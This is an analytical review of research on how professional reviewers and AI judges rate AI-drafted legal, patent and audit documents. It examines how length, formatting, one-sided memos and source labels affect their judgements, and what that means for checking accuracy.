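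This calibration matched the length of the models' answers to that of a typical professor's, but it did not match the lengths of the two answers in each pair. The samples were also not the answers that the professors later judged, and the paper does not report the average length of those answers. A quarter of the samples had fewer than 50 words, the minimum set in the models' instructions. If the professors' later answers varied in the same way, about a quarter of them were shorter than any model answer that followed the instructions.

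In the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, says that the models' answers were often more complete, covering unusual cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors, who had less time, tended to go straight to the point. This is compatible with the calibration, since a model with a 90-word target will usually use all 90 words, while a professor who can settle the matter in 40 may stop there.

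### What surface features explain

To find out how much of the preference came from the way the answers were written, Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of each answer. A program calculated them from words and sentence patterns, without considering meaning. The researchers then took the difference between the two answers in each pair and used a logistic regression to predict the professors' choices:

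P(A preferred) = σ(b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂ + … + b₇Δ₇)

Here Δ is the difference in a feature, measured in standard deviations, and b is the weight that best fits the choices. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The last column of the table shows how often reviewers would choose answer A over an otherwise evenly matched answer B if A had one standard deviation more of the feature.

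| Feature | Weight (95% interval) | Even match becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | 0.634 (0.474 to 0.795) | 65% |
| Teaching support | −0.371 (−0.506 to −0.236) | 41% |
| Clarity | −0.262 (−0.391 to −0.133) | 43% |
| Confident tone | 0.060 (−0.029 to 0.148) | 51% |
| Legal anchors | −0.058 (−0.145 to 0.029) | 49% |
| Nuance of reasoning | 0.018 (−0.061 to 0.097) | 50% |
| Organisation | −0.006 (−0.115 to 0.102) | 50% |

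Length was the only feature clearly associated with winning. That fits the hip-surgery ratings and the French votes, in which length also mattered most when answers were short.

The negative weights are more surprising. "Clarity" here is the Flesch reading-ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, so the professors tended to prefer text that was harder to read by this measure. A simple fluency effect would produce the opposite. The professors may have found terms such as "promissory estoppel" easy to read, as Oppenheimer suspected experts do with their own jargon, or the harder text may have been more precise. "Teaching support" combines the rate of question marks with the rate of phrases meant to guide a learner, so its negative weight may only mean that the professors wanted answers rather than more questions.

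The weight for organisation is weak evidence about the effect of headings and lists. The models were told not to use bullet points, and the researchers made the typography uniform before the professors judged the answers, so the professors were not responding to visible formatting.

Salinas and colleagues then used the regression to predict how often each model would beat the professors based on these features alone. They sorted the comparisons into ten groups by predicted win rate and compared the predictions with the actual results. The models consistently won more often than predicted, and the gap was especially large in the group with the lowest predicted win rate.

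A rough calculation also suggests that length cannot explain the whole result. With a weight of 0.634, the models' answers would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations longer than the professors' to win 75% of the time through length alone. If the answers varied in length as much as the professors' samples did, the models' answers would be more than twice as long as the professors'. Such a gap is unlikely after the calibration, but hard to rule out without the actual word counts.

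### Whether the remaining gap reflects accuracy

The researchers conclude that the content of the answers plausibly explains the rest of the models' advantage. That is probably right, but the size of the remaining gap does not measure how much content mattered, because the regression covers only measured features. A smooth transition or a reassuring opening sentence could please a professor without affecting any of the seven scores, and the gap would then include its effect.

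The regression may also err in the other direction. Like style control, it may attribute some of the effect of better content to length, especially because it includes no term for who wrote the answer. The remaining gap would then understate the importance of content.

A professor may prefer an answer that covers an extra exception even if it gets that exception slightly wrong, so better content is not necessarily more accurate. Nobody graded the answers for correctness. That would have been feasible for many of them, because the professors who wrote the questions had labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. The models did about as well on those 24 questions as on the rest.

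The harm flags come closest to a measure of accuracy. A professor who saw a serious misstatement of contract law in a short answer would very likely have flagged it, so the models' low flag rate is fairly good evidence that their answers contained few glaring errors. It is weaker evidence about subtle errors, because each comparison in a trial run took an average of 45 seconds, about as long as it takes to read two 90-word answers. A flag could also mean that an answer was too curt or confusing to help a student, which is more likely in an answer a professor wrote in three minutes than in a model's.

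Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because those who saw the same pair agreed more often than their common preference for Gemini required. This comparison provides no evidence of a shared standard. If K professors judge a pair and m of them are in the minority, the paper's measure of agreement exceeds its minimum by 2m(m − 1) / K(K − 1), which is never negative, whatever the professors choose.

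Comparing the professors' agreement with chance would be more informative. Two judges who each picked Gemini 75.92% of the time, but otherwise at random, would agree on about 63% of pairs. The professors agreed on about 65% for hypothetical situations and for doctrine, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy. Only the policy figure is well above chance, although the researchers say that a separate analysis of correlations between judges also supports their view. Even strong agreement could come from a shared preference for longer answers.

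### Longer legal documents and the AI label

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) tested how lawyers and law students reacted to length in a document rather than an answer. They rated a brief and a verbose version of an acknowledgement of debt, labelled as written by either a person or an AI model. They generally preferred the verbose version, but rated it lower when labelled as AI-generated than the brief version labelled as human-written. They also consistently judged documents labelled as human-written to be more correct.

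The preference for the verbose version is weak evidence of bias, because a fuller legal document can protect the parties better. The label's effect is harder to defend, because the label carries no information about what a document says. The professors' blind comparisons leave out this effect, which matters in ordinary practice because a lawyer who checks an AI draft usually knows where it came from. That knowledge may offset the good impression that length makes, without necessarily helping her tell good drafts from bad ones.

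### A Polish exam with two sets of marks

Salinas and colleagues also used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to extend their comparison to newer models. They first checked its choices and found that it agreed with the majority of the professors as often as the most typical professor did. An AI judge can therefore imitate experts' preferences quite well, but this does not show that it can find the legal errors that experts find when they mark a text closely.

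In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) compared an AI judge with a real examining committee. In 2025, three models took the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the practical part, candidates write a judgment from the facts of a case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must avoid fundamental errors. The committee marked the models' judgments by its usual standards, and GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis of the case.

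The table gives the scores for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, in that order. The totals include one further criterion worth ten points.

| Criterion | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (of 30) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (of 30) | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (of 20) | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
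| Language and style (of 10) | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total (of 100) | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

GPT-4o's and the committee's marks are close for the language of GPT-4.1 and Claude and furthest apart on the law. Claude cited provisions that do not exist, but GPT-4o's only criticism on this point was that some provisions were "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". GPT-4o deducted two points from Bielik's judgment for relying on the wrong paragraph of Article 107, which it called a minor discrepancy. The committee considered that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue of the case.

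A lack of information does not fully explain GPT-4o's problem, because its instructions contained the right answer. At least once, it identified a difference between the draft and that answer but gave the difference too little weight. All three judgments also got the composition of the panel wrong, and none of GPT-4o's criticisms mentions this, although the answer key covered it.

Many of GPT-4o's criticisms were about presentation. It deducted five points from GPT-4.1's judgment for construction because the sections weren't clearly separated and labeled, while the committee gave the same judgment 18 out of 20. Claude's judgment, the longest at more than 3,500 words, got GPT-4o's highest total. That may be a coincidence, since there were only three texts and GPT-4o did complain about excessive detail.

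According to Karp and colleagues, the committee's members also had the impression at first that the judgments were legally valid. They changed their minds on closer examination, and said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This suggests that a professional appearance can make a judgment seem more correct even to specialists, but that careful reading can remove the effect. The evidence is only a recollection, however, because nobody recorded the members' first impressions as scores.

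The exam also covered only one case, and the committee knew AI models had written the judgments, which may have made it harsher. Its members denied this, saying the judgments were so much worse than human candidates' that authorship made no difference. The models are all long out of date, so the result doesn't show how a current model would do as a candidate or an examiner.

The committee may have judged the answers much more harshly than the contracts professors did because it read them more closely. Its members had to award points for specific legal provisions, so they needed to know each one or look it up, while the professors only had to say which of two answers they preferred. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the judging method was responsible.

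Nyarko describes a similar case in the interview. His lab had a version of Claude Opus draft a company charter from a summary of the agreed terms. The draft looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contract law but does not specialise in venture financing. A colleague who does specialise in it called the draft worthless. When the lab supplied detailed industry templates and broke the task into steps, several specialists judged the new drafts to be high quality. Nyarko presents this as an anecdote, not a rigorous study, but it is consistent with the experiments with irrelevant equations, in which training in a neighbouring field gave little protection. Law firms may therefore need reviewers who specialise in the kind of document being drafted.

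### What agreement on patent drafts hides

An AI judge may also agree with a lawyer overall but not on the parts that matter most. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write complete patent drafts from scientific reports. An AI judge scored each draft five times on five qualities, using a scale of 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores. A patent attorney independently scored drafts on the same qualities, which gave 22 matched pairs of scores.

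In the table, the correlation shows how similarly the judge and the attorney ranked the drafts. The last column shows how much higher the judge's scores were on average.

| Quality | Correlation | Judge's score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Resilience under examination | 0.042 | +1.58 |
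| Overall | 0.717 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation looks reassuring mainly because the judge and the attorney ranked the drafts similarly on figures and technical disclosure. Their rankings were almost unrelated on the strength of the claims, which define what a patent's owner can stop others from doing, and barely matched on how well a draft would withstand a patent examiner's objections. Good figures are part of a patent's content, but they are easier to assess at a glance than the scope of a claim.

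The low correlation for claims does not show that the judge was bad at assessing them. The two scores differed by only 0.32 points on average, so the judge and the attorney probably each gave most of the drafts nearly the same score, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores vary so little. The sample is also small, and by a standard calculation the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.50. The study does show that the judge's scores are no help in choosing between these drafts on their claims.

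On the other four qualities, the judge scored almost every draft more leniently than the attorney did. The average absolute difference between their scores equals the average difference to two decimal places, which can happen only if almost all the differences go the same way. For figures and disclosure, the judge was also fairly good at distinguishing stronger drafts from weaker ones.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also used the AI judge's comments to revise drafts. Over four rounds of revision, scores for drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode rose from 5.43 to 6.71 on the judge's scale, compared with 6.33 when the model revised without the comments. The researchers warn that a higher score does not establish that an attorney would see an improvement. A firm that revised its drafts until an AI judge approved could end up with better figures and fuller descriptions but no stronger claims.

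### When invented citations get past a reviewer

The Polish committee caught Claude's invented provisions because its members knew the statute. Reviewers who don't know the relevant law may miss invented references, which have been common even in specialised products. Karp and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and colleagues, first released in 2024, that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial AI tools for legal research. Courts have since received filings that cite nonexistent decisions, including some from lawyers who were supposed to have checked the citations.

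Such a filing proves that checking failed, but not why. A partner may have assumed that an associate had checked every citation, while the associate assumed that the research tool had. Somebody may have added the citation after the review, or the deadline may have left no time for one. A lawyer may also have read the draft, found it professional and seen no reason to look further. Presentation would have contributed to the mistake only in that last case.

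Court papers can sometimes help explain why a reviewer missed an invented citation, if the firm has to say who reviewed which version and which citations they opened. But they can't show whether the same lawyer would have caught it in a plainer draft. Counting cases doesn't help either, because invented citations that reviewers catch rarely become public. A firm could learn more by putting a few invented citations in internal practice memos, randomly giving each reviewer a plain or formatted version, and comparing how many citations each group catches.

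## Auditors reviewing working papers and AI specialists' memos

For more than twenty years, audit researchers have varied the form of documents and given them to professional reviewers, though people, not AI, wrote most of the documents. When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, junior auditors carry out the tests and record them in working papers. A more senior auditor then reads the papers and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, describes the papers in *AS 1215* as giving the reviewer written evidence for the auditor's significant conclusions. Canada's public auditors must write theirs so that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can follow the work and the reasoning, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *3071 Review of audit work and documentation*. Reviewers also talk to the preparer,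 but because they did not carry out the tests, they judge the conclusion largely from the document.

Rich, Solomon and Trotman proposed in 1997 that audit review is partly persuasion. Preparers want reviewers to accept their work, because they have to redo whatever a reviewer rejects and because reviewers' opinions affect their careers. So they have a reason to "stylize" their working papers, for instance by giving the most space to evidence for their conclusion, or by documenting most carefully whatever a particular manager likes to check. A stylized working paper need not contain anything false. Rich and colleagues expected reviewers to know about stylizing, because they were once preparers themselves, and to allow for it when deciding how far to trust a conclusion.

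A language model has no manager to impress, but training on human approval can have a similar result.

### How reviewers react to a slanted memo

Reviewers seem to allow for slant in a memo, at least when they can see it. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, asked auditors to review a memo about whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. The preparer had concluded that the client either could or could not collect the money. Some memos were neutral, and others emphasised the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted, so the slant backfired, rather as the faint toner did in Oppenheimer's experiment.

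Distrust of one-sided memos only partly protects reviewers against polished drafts, because a preparer can also argue one-sidedly for a correct conclusion. A reviewer who trusts every slanted memo less becomes less lenient, but she may not get better at telling correct conclusions from incorrect ones.

Reviewers also have to notice the slant before they can discount it. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) found strong evidence that auditors stylize workpapers for their own reviewers, but the same auditors were less aware of preparers doing this to them. This is odd, since most reviewers are also reviewed by someone more senior and should know the practice from their own work.

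Reviewers who expect preparers to stylize their workpapers can still look for errors in the wrong place. Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, studied how well reviewers caught errors in conclusions and errors in documentation when preparers had emphasized one kind more than the other. Reviewers' expectations about stylizing helped them in some cases and hindered them in others, depending on their rank and how sensitive they were to stylizing. A manager who has learned that juniors hide weak conclusions behind tidy records may therefore be well prepared for such papers but badly prepared for ones whose well-presented conclusions hide weak records. Such expectations may transfer even less well to AI drafts, whose mistakes can turn up in different places.

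### Three ways to write a memo about fraud

The structure of a memo can also mislead the person writing it. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos*, Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003) gave auditors a case based on a real client that had experienced fraud. The auditors assessed the client's control environment, which is the attitudes and arrangements in a company that should prevent fraud, and justified their assessment in one of three kinds of memo. A supporting memo gives the evidence for the writer's conclusion, a balanced memo gives the important evidence on both sides, and a component memo does the same separately for each part of the control environment.

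The component memo looks the most thorough, but it produced the most misleading result. Auditors who wrote one thought the company's controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the other auditors did. The kind of memo also affected the reviewing auditors' judgements.

*The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*, a follow-up by Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, shows in more detail how this happens, using an updated version of the same case. The researchers paired 54 preparers, who had four years' experience on average, with 54 reviewers, who had nearly nine. The case file contained 126 pieces of evidence. After writing their memos, the preparers rated ten risk factors from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Two people from the original audit and three audit partners had established that six of the factors were strengths and four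 were serious weaknesses, including managers' willingness to override controls.

Each reviewer then received the same case file, one preparer's memo and that preparer's ratings, and rated the ten factors again.

| | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of evidence in the memo | 21.0 | 27.9 | 51.9 |
| Evidence favourable to the company | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
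| Preparers' rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Preparers' rating of the six strengths | 6.89 | 7.43 | 7.28 |
| Reviewers' rating of the four weaknesses | 4.04 | 3.92 | 4.60 |

Preparers who wrote component memos rated the weaknesses about 1.7 points more favourably than the other two groups did, and their ratings were further from the three partners'. But they rated the strengths about the same as everyone else. The gap between their ratings of strengths and weaknesses was 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 for preparers who wrote supporting memos and 3.5 for those who wrote balanced ones. The component structure therefore made preparers worse at telling strengths from weaknesses. If it had only made them more lenient, their ratings of the strengths should have risen too.

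The researchers attribute this to dilution. Most facts about a company are favourable, even when someone is stealing from it, so an auditor who has to write something about every component records a lot of good news. The few serious weaknesses then carry less weight in the longer list. Dilution differs from padding because every item may be true and relevant. It's also a reason to be careful with templates, since a memo with a heading for every topic may make the one that matters easy to miss.

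Reviewers corrected much of the problem by rating the weaknesses a full point lower than the component preparers had. This removed about 60% of the difference between that group and the other two. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but with only 18 reviewers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The ratings seem to have depended on reviewers' experience. Among reviewers of component memos, the half with more experience of reviewing control environments gave the weaknesses an average of 3.79, about the same as reviewers of the other memos. The less experienced half gave them 5.03. This fits the idea that knowledge of the exact task protects a reviewer, but each half had only about nine people, and they rated their own experience. The link between experience and correction was significantly stronger for component memos than for the other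 two, but only on one-tailed tests (p = 0.024 and 0.029).

The experiment isolated the effect of structure well for preparers, because they all had the same 126 pieces of evidence. It did so much less well for reviewers, because their memos differed in content as well as structure and they could see the preparer's ratings. A less experienced reviewer who rated a weakness too favourably may have been swayed by 52 neatly sorted pieces of evidence, or may have started from the preparer's rating of 6 and not adjusted it enough.

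### Electronic review and weaker papers

Reviewers can also fail to notice that a document is poor. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) examined what happens to preparers' work when firms replace a meeting with a review by email and online files. *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, 2009) followed the effect through to the reviewer, matching preparers with reviewers and varying whether the review was electronic or face to face.

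Preparers generally documented their work less well when the review was electronic. Reviewers often failed to recognise and compensate for the weaker papers, so their own judgements were worse. The researchers measured the gap between the documentation's actual quality and the quality reviewers perceived, and concluded that this gap explained the effect of review format on reviewers' judgements.

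An earlier conference version, *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation* (2007), more bluntly described reviewers as "unable to recognize and compensate" for the weaker working papers. The published wording, that electronic review often resulted in lower-quality judgements, is safer to rely on. The explanation is less certain than the effect because the researchers assigned the review format but not the gap in perceived quality, which could be correlated with other differences between the groups.

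The experiment shows that professional reviewers can overrate a document when nobody has tried to make it look better than it is. It didn't vary length or headings, so it can't show which features made weak papers look adequate. Reviewing an AI draft resembles the electronic condition in that the reviewer has no junior to question in person. She can question the model, but she must also check its replies.

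### An AI specialist and a $28 million disagreement

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) reports the auditing experiment closest to the review of an AI draft. When a company's accounts contain a complicated estimate, auditors often ask a valuation specialist to make an independent one. Commerford and Holman asked 98 audit managers, with about seven years' experience on average, to act on such a specialist's memo.

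The client was a fictional insurance company that had set aside $560 million for future claims. The specialist's figure was $588 million, and the $28 million difference was large enough to matter for the audit. Management and the specialist disagreed mainly about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Management expected travel to stay 16% below normal, while the specialist expected it to be only 10% below, which would mean more accidents and therefore more claims.

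Commerford and Holman randomly varied whether the specialist was a group of people within the audit firm or the firm's own AI system, and whether the memo was brief or detailed. Both versions gave the method, the 10% assumption and the conclusion. The detailed version added a section of about 200 words, with five bullet points on why travel would recover. Managers then recommended how much the client should add to its reserve. A larger amount meant they relied more on the specialist and less on the client's management.

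| Specialist | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| People in the firm | $19.2 million (69% of the difference) | $15.7 million (56%) |
| AI system | $12.8 million (46%) | $16.7 million (60%) |

When the memo was brief, managers relied considerably less on the AI system than on human specialists, although the memos from both sources had the same content. This reluctance to follow a machine is called algorithm aversion. When the memo was detailed, the difference almost disappeared, because the added detail raised reliance on the AI system by $3.9 million and lowered reliance on the human specialists by $3.5 million.

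Neither change is significant alone, even on the one-tailed tests the researchers used (p = 0.10 for the AI system and 0.13 for people). The test of whether detail worked differently for the two sources gave a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, or about 0.09 two-tailed. The researchers put more weight on a planned test with a p-value of 0.04, but that test gives both detailed-memo groups a weight of zero, so it compares only the two brief-memo groups and provides no direct evidence about detail. The difference between the sources when the memo was brief is fairly well supported, while the effect of detail is plausible but needs replication.

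Audit managers' average reliance on the specialists was almost the same whether the memos were brief ($16.0 million) or long and bulleted ($16.2 million). If the longer format simply impressed managers, it should have raised reliance on both kinds of specialist. But the sample was small enough that a true average effect of $4 million in either direction would be compatible with this result, so it rules out only a large general effect.

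### What the five bullet points added

Commerford and Holman interpret their results with the elaboration likelihood model, in which readers who cannot examine the arguments rely on simple cues. On this account, managers given a brief memo had little to examine and relied on whether a person or a machine wrote it, whereas the extra text in a detailed memo informed them, so they could judge the reasons. Since the reasons were identical, they reached similar figures for both sources.

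Some evidence supports this. Managers who read the AI system's detailed memo agreed more with its assumptions than those who read the brief one, and managers who agreed more proposed larger adjustments. Readers of the detailed memos also tended to say they understood the specialist's work better. The fall in reliance on human specialists makes sense too, because explaining an uncertain forecast gives a critical reader something to dispute. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research by Kadous, Koonce and Towry, who found that extra detail can make a proposal less persuasive for this reason.

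The other evidence that detail made managers think harder is thin. Managers who received more detail took longer over the case, but they also had 200 more words to read, and the difference was not significant by the usual standard. They also used slightly more words such as "how" and "what" when they explained their decisions, which the researchers treat as a sign of deeper thought. In the example the researchers quote, however, the manager defers to the firm's valuation group instead of judging its reasons, recommending the full $28 million because the group specialises in these estimates and knows what to expect.

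The reasons themselves are also weaker than they look. The bullet points mention more air passengers, rising sales of recreational vehicles and busier parks. Park visits peaked at 64% above a baseline, but the peak was in July and the baseline was in January and February, when parks are usually quieter. More importantly, both sides already expected travel to recover from its low point in 2020, when it had fallen by half. They disagreed about whether it would stop at 84% or 90% of normal, and nothing in the five points supports one figure over the other. A manager who became more confident in the AI system's 10% because of these points was accepting evidence that was relevant but did not settle the question, as some of the physicians did with guideline passages about skin disease.

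Managers who read the detailed memo still took the source into account. They rated the specialist's assumptions as much more subjective if people had made them (5.63 out of 7) than if the AI system had (4.29). The assumptions were the same, so some managers apparently considered a machine's forecast about driving habits more objective than a person's.

The detail probably did some of both. Managers probably wanted a reason before they would follow an unfamiliar system against the client, which is sensible, and then did not test the reasons very hard. They may also have wanted something to put in their own working papers, because an auditor who asks a client to add $17 million to its reserve has to explain why. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because the detailed memo was longer, had a bulleted list and contained more information. A third memo with 200 words that only restated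 the method would have shown how much of the effect came from length and layout.

Nobody knew the right reserve, since it depended on future driving, so greater reliance on the AI system might have been an improvement or a mistake. In this case, relying more on the system also meant being tougher on the client, so auditors who accepted the memo too readily would have looked the same as auditors who were too sceptical of management.

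The experiment also predates ChatGPT. Its AI system was a fictional forecasting tool, not a language model, and only 18 of the 98 managers had ever used an AI system. Managers in 2026 have much more experience with AI and may no longer discount a brief AI memo by the same amount. Auditors still discount good AI-based advice, though. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments in which the researchers attribute this partly to defensiveness, with auditors who feel their own AI skills are inadequate giving such advice less weight to protect themselves. Those experiments did not vary how the advice was presented.

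### Accountants and tax advisers checking AI drafts

There seems to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which accountants or tax advisers checked a language model's drafts while researchers varied the drafts' length or layout. Accountants were among the graders for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, but they compared finished work rather than checking a draft for errors.

The closest recent studies are about advice. In *On humans and AI*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026) had people play a finance director deciding whether to end a biased reporting policy. Investors already knew about the bias and corrected for it, so ending the policy might mislead them for a while. Participants followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation, and tended to discount it or even react against it when it did not. This resembles Commerford and Holman's result with the AI system and has the same limitation,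 since the dilemma had no correct answer and an explanation adds content as well as length. Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* compares reliance on advice from AI and from accountants, but the participants are taxpayers who prepare their own returns and have much less knowledge to check the advice with.

The older experiments can fill part of the gap, because they are reasonable evidence of how auditors respond to a memo that is one-sided or that includes a few serious problems among many reassuring facts. Language models can produce both. *Testing Gen AI platforms*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an informal trial in which Claude judged an audit client to be low-risk. Claude cited the client's long relationship with its auditors and its lack of a significant history of misstatements, although it had no information about past misstatements. It overlooked the new finance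 director and the high turnover of finance staff. An auditor would recognise this as a supporting memo for the wrong conclusion, and Tan and Yip-Ow's results suggest that many reviewers would be wary of it if they noticed the slant.

The older auditing experiments are a poor substitute for studies of AI output on the effects of length and headings. Longer memos in these experiments always contained more evidence too, so none of them tested length alone, as the padded reviews at NeurIPS did. Human preparers also differ from models in ways that matter for review. A junior auditor knows that a particular manager will read the papers and may ask about them, and a manager who has worked with the junior before knows roughly how much to trust the junior's work.

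There also seems to be no experiment on whether accountants accept a conclusion more readily when a draft cites an accounting standard or a tax ruling. The best available evidence probably comes from the physicians who judged cited guideline passages. Applying an accounting standard, like applying a clinical guideline, takes judgement, and a draft can cite the correct standard on revenue and still put the revenue in the wrong year. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* uses a 2026 US Tax Court case, *Clinco*, to warn tax professionals about invented citations, but the case, like the court filings by lawyers, provides no evidence about layout.

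A planned study may help explain why reviewers check less than they should. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on whether automating audit work with generative AI makes auditors less motivated and whether their judgement suffers on a later task. If their judgement does suffer, an auditor who has spent the morning accepting AI drafts could rely more on presentation in the afternoon, although the experiments will not test that directly.

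Recent figures on investment memos suggest that accountants should be wary of treating length as a sign of reliability. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four recent AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies and checked 77,272 financial claims in them against official sources. The sources contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. But the memos averaged 54 claims each, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

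If each claim has a chance p of being wrong and errors are independent, a memo with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1.5%, that probability is 26% for a memo of 20 claims and 56% for a memo of 54. The actual rates were lower than the formula gives, probably because errors tended to occur together in the same memos. Even so, at a given error rate, a memo with more claims is more likely to contain an error, so a reviewer is wrong to treat a longer memo as safer unless she has time to check the additional claims.

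## How the scoring method changes what experts reward

Experts can judge a draft as a whole, score it against a list of criteria, or check its claims one at a time. Each method draws their attention to different things, so neat formatting might earn a draft a lot of credit under one method and none under another. This may be one reason the Polish examiners were harsher on AI answers than the contracts professors.

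### Choosing between finished documents

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared whole pieces of work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurses, and its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation ranked unlabelled documents, spreadsheets or slides, some by AI models and some by a human professional, and explained their choices. They often considered structure, style and format as well as correctness.

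Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better, even though GPT-5 was more accurate in areas such as following instructions and calculating. Claude stood out for document formatting and slide layout. Layout may not fully explain its lead, because Claude ran in its own app with an upgraded feature for creating files.

The graders' reasons for preferring the human's work also differed by model. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting faults. After GPT-5 was given a new prompt with instructions to convert its files into images and inspect them, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious faults fell to 64%, and its win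 rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also included instructions to check for correctness and avoid wordiness, so better layout may not explain the whole gain.

A win rate doesn't show how serious the losses were, because it counts a report with ugly slides and one with a dangerous recommendation as one loss each. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they called about 3% of it catastrophic and another 26% unfit for use. They considered about half acceptable but weaker than the human's work, and the remaining 23% better than the human's.

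These scores are out of date. In later results on the same tasks, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's benchmark results. A document can also beat another without being good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

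### Presentation as part of professional quality

GDPval's graders may have been right to reward good formatting. A client cannot use a slide with half its text cut off, and a nurse on shift needs to find the dose quickly. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work, and one listed readability and the client's formatting standards alongside legal accuracy. AI companies also sell their models on this basis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

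On this view, a grader who prefers the clearer of two equally accurate memos is right. That seems correct if the question is which memo is better work. Presentation misleads a grader only when it changes her belief about whether the memo is accurate, or when she lets it outweigh an error that matters more. A single overall verdict does not show whether either has happened.

The difference matters when someone uses win rates to estimate savings. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it is unsatisfactory. Her expected time is

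E[T] = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work (109 minutes on average), H is the time to do the task without AI (404 minutes on average), and w is the model's win rate (39% for GPT-5). With GPT-5, the expected time is about 360 minutes, 11% less than without AI.

If better layout raised w by five points, the formula would add another 20 minutes of savings per task. That is fair if bad layout was the reason the expert had to redo the work, but if good layout only stopped her noticing errors, somebody will have to deal with them later. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

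Whole-document comparison removes very few presentation cues. Patwardhan and colleagues did not show graders the models' names but left style and content unchanged, so a grader could sometimes guess the source from OpenAI's dashes or Claude's use of the first person. The method is also slow when graders are careful, with each comparison taking over an hour on average. Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting ties as half, whereas graders choosing at random in an even contest would agree about half the time.

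### Rubrics against preferences

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, makes experts look for particular things, which should leave less room for a general impression. Yang and colleagues compared rubrics with paired preferences on their 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written documents for each task at three intended levels of quality, and legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against the rubric or compared the three in pairs.

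| | Rubric | Paired preference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the lawyers' combined judgements put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. Preferences look much better on this measure than on the first because it pools many votes, about 17 for each pair of levels per task. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time.

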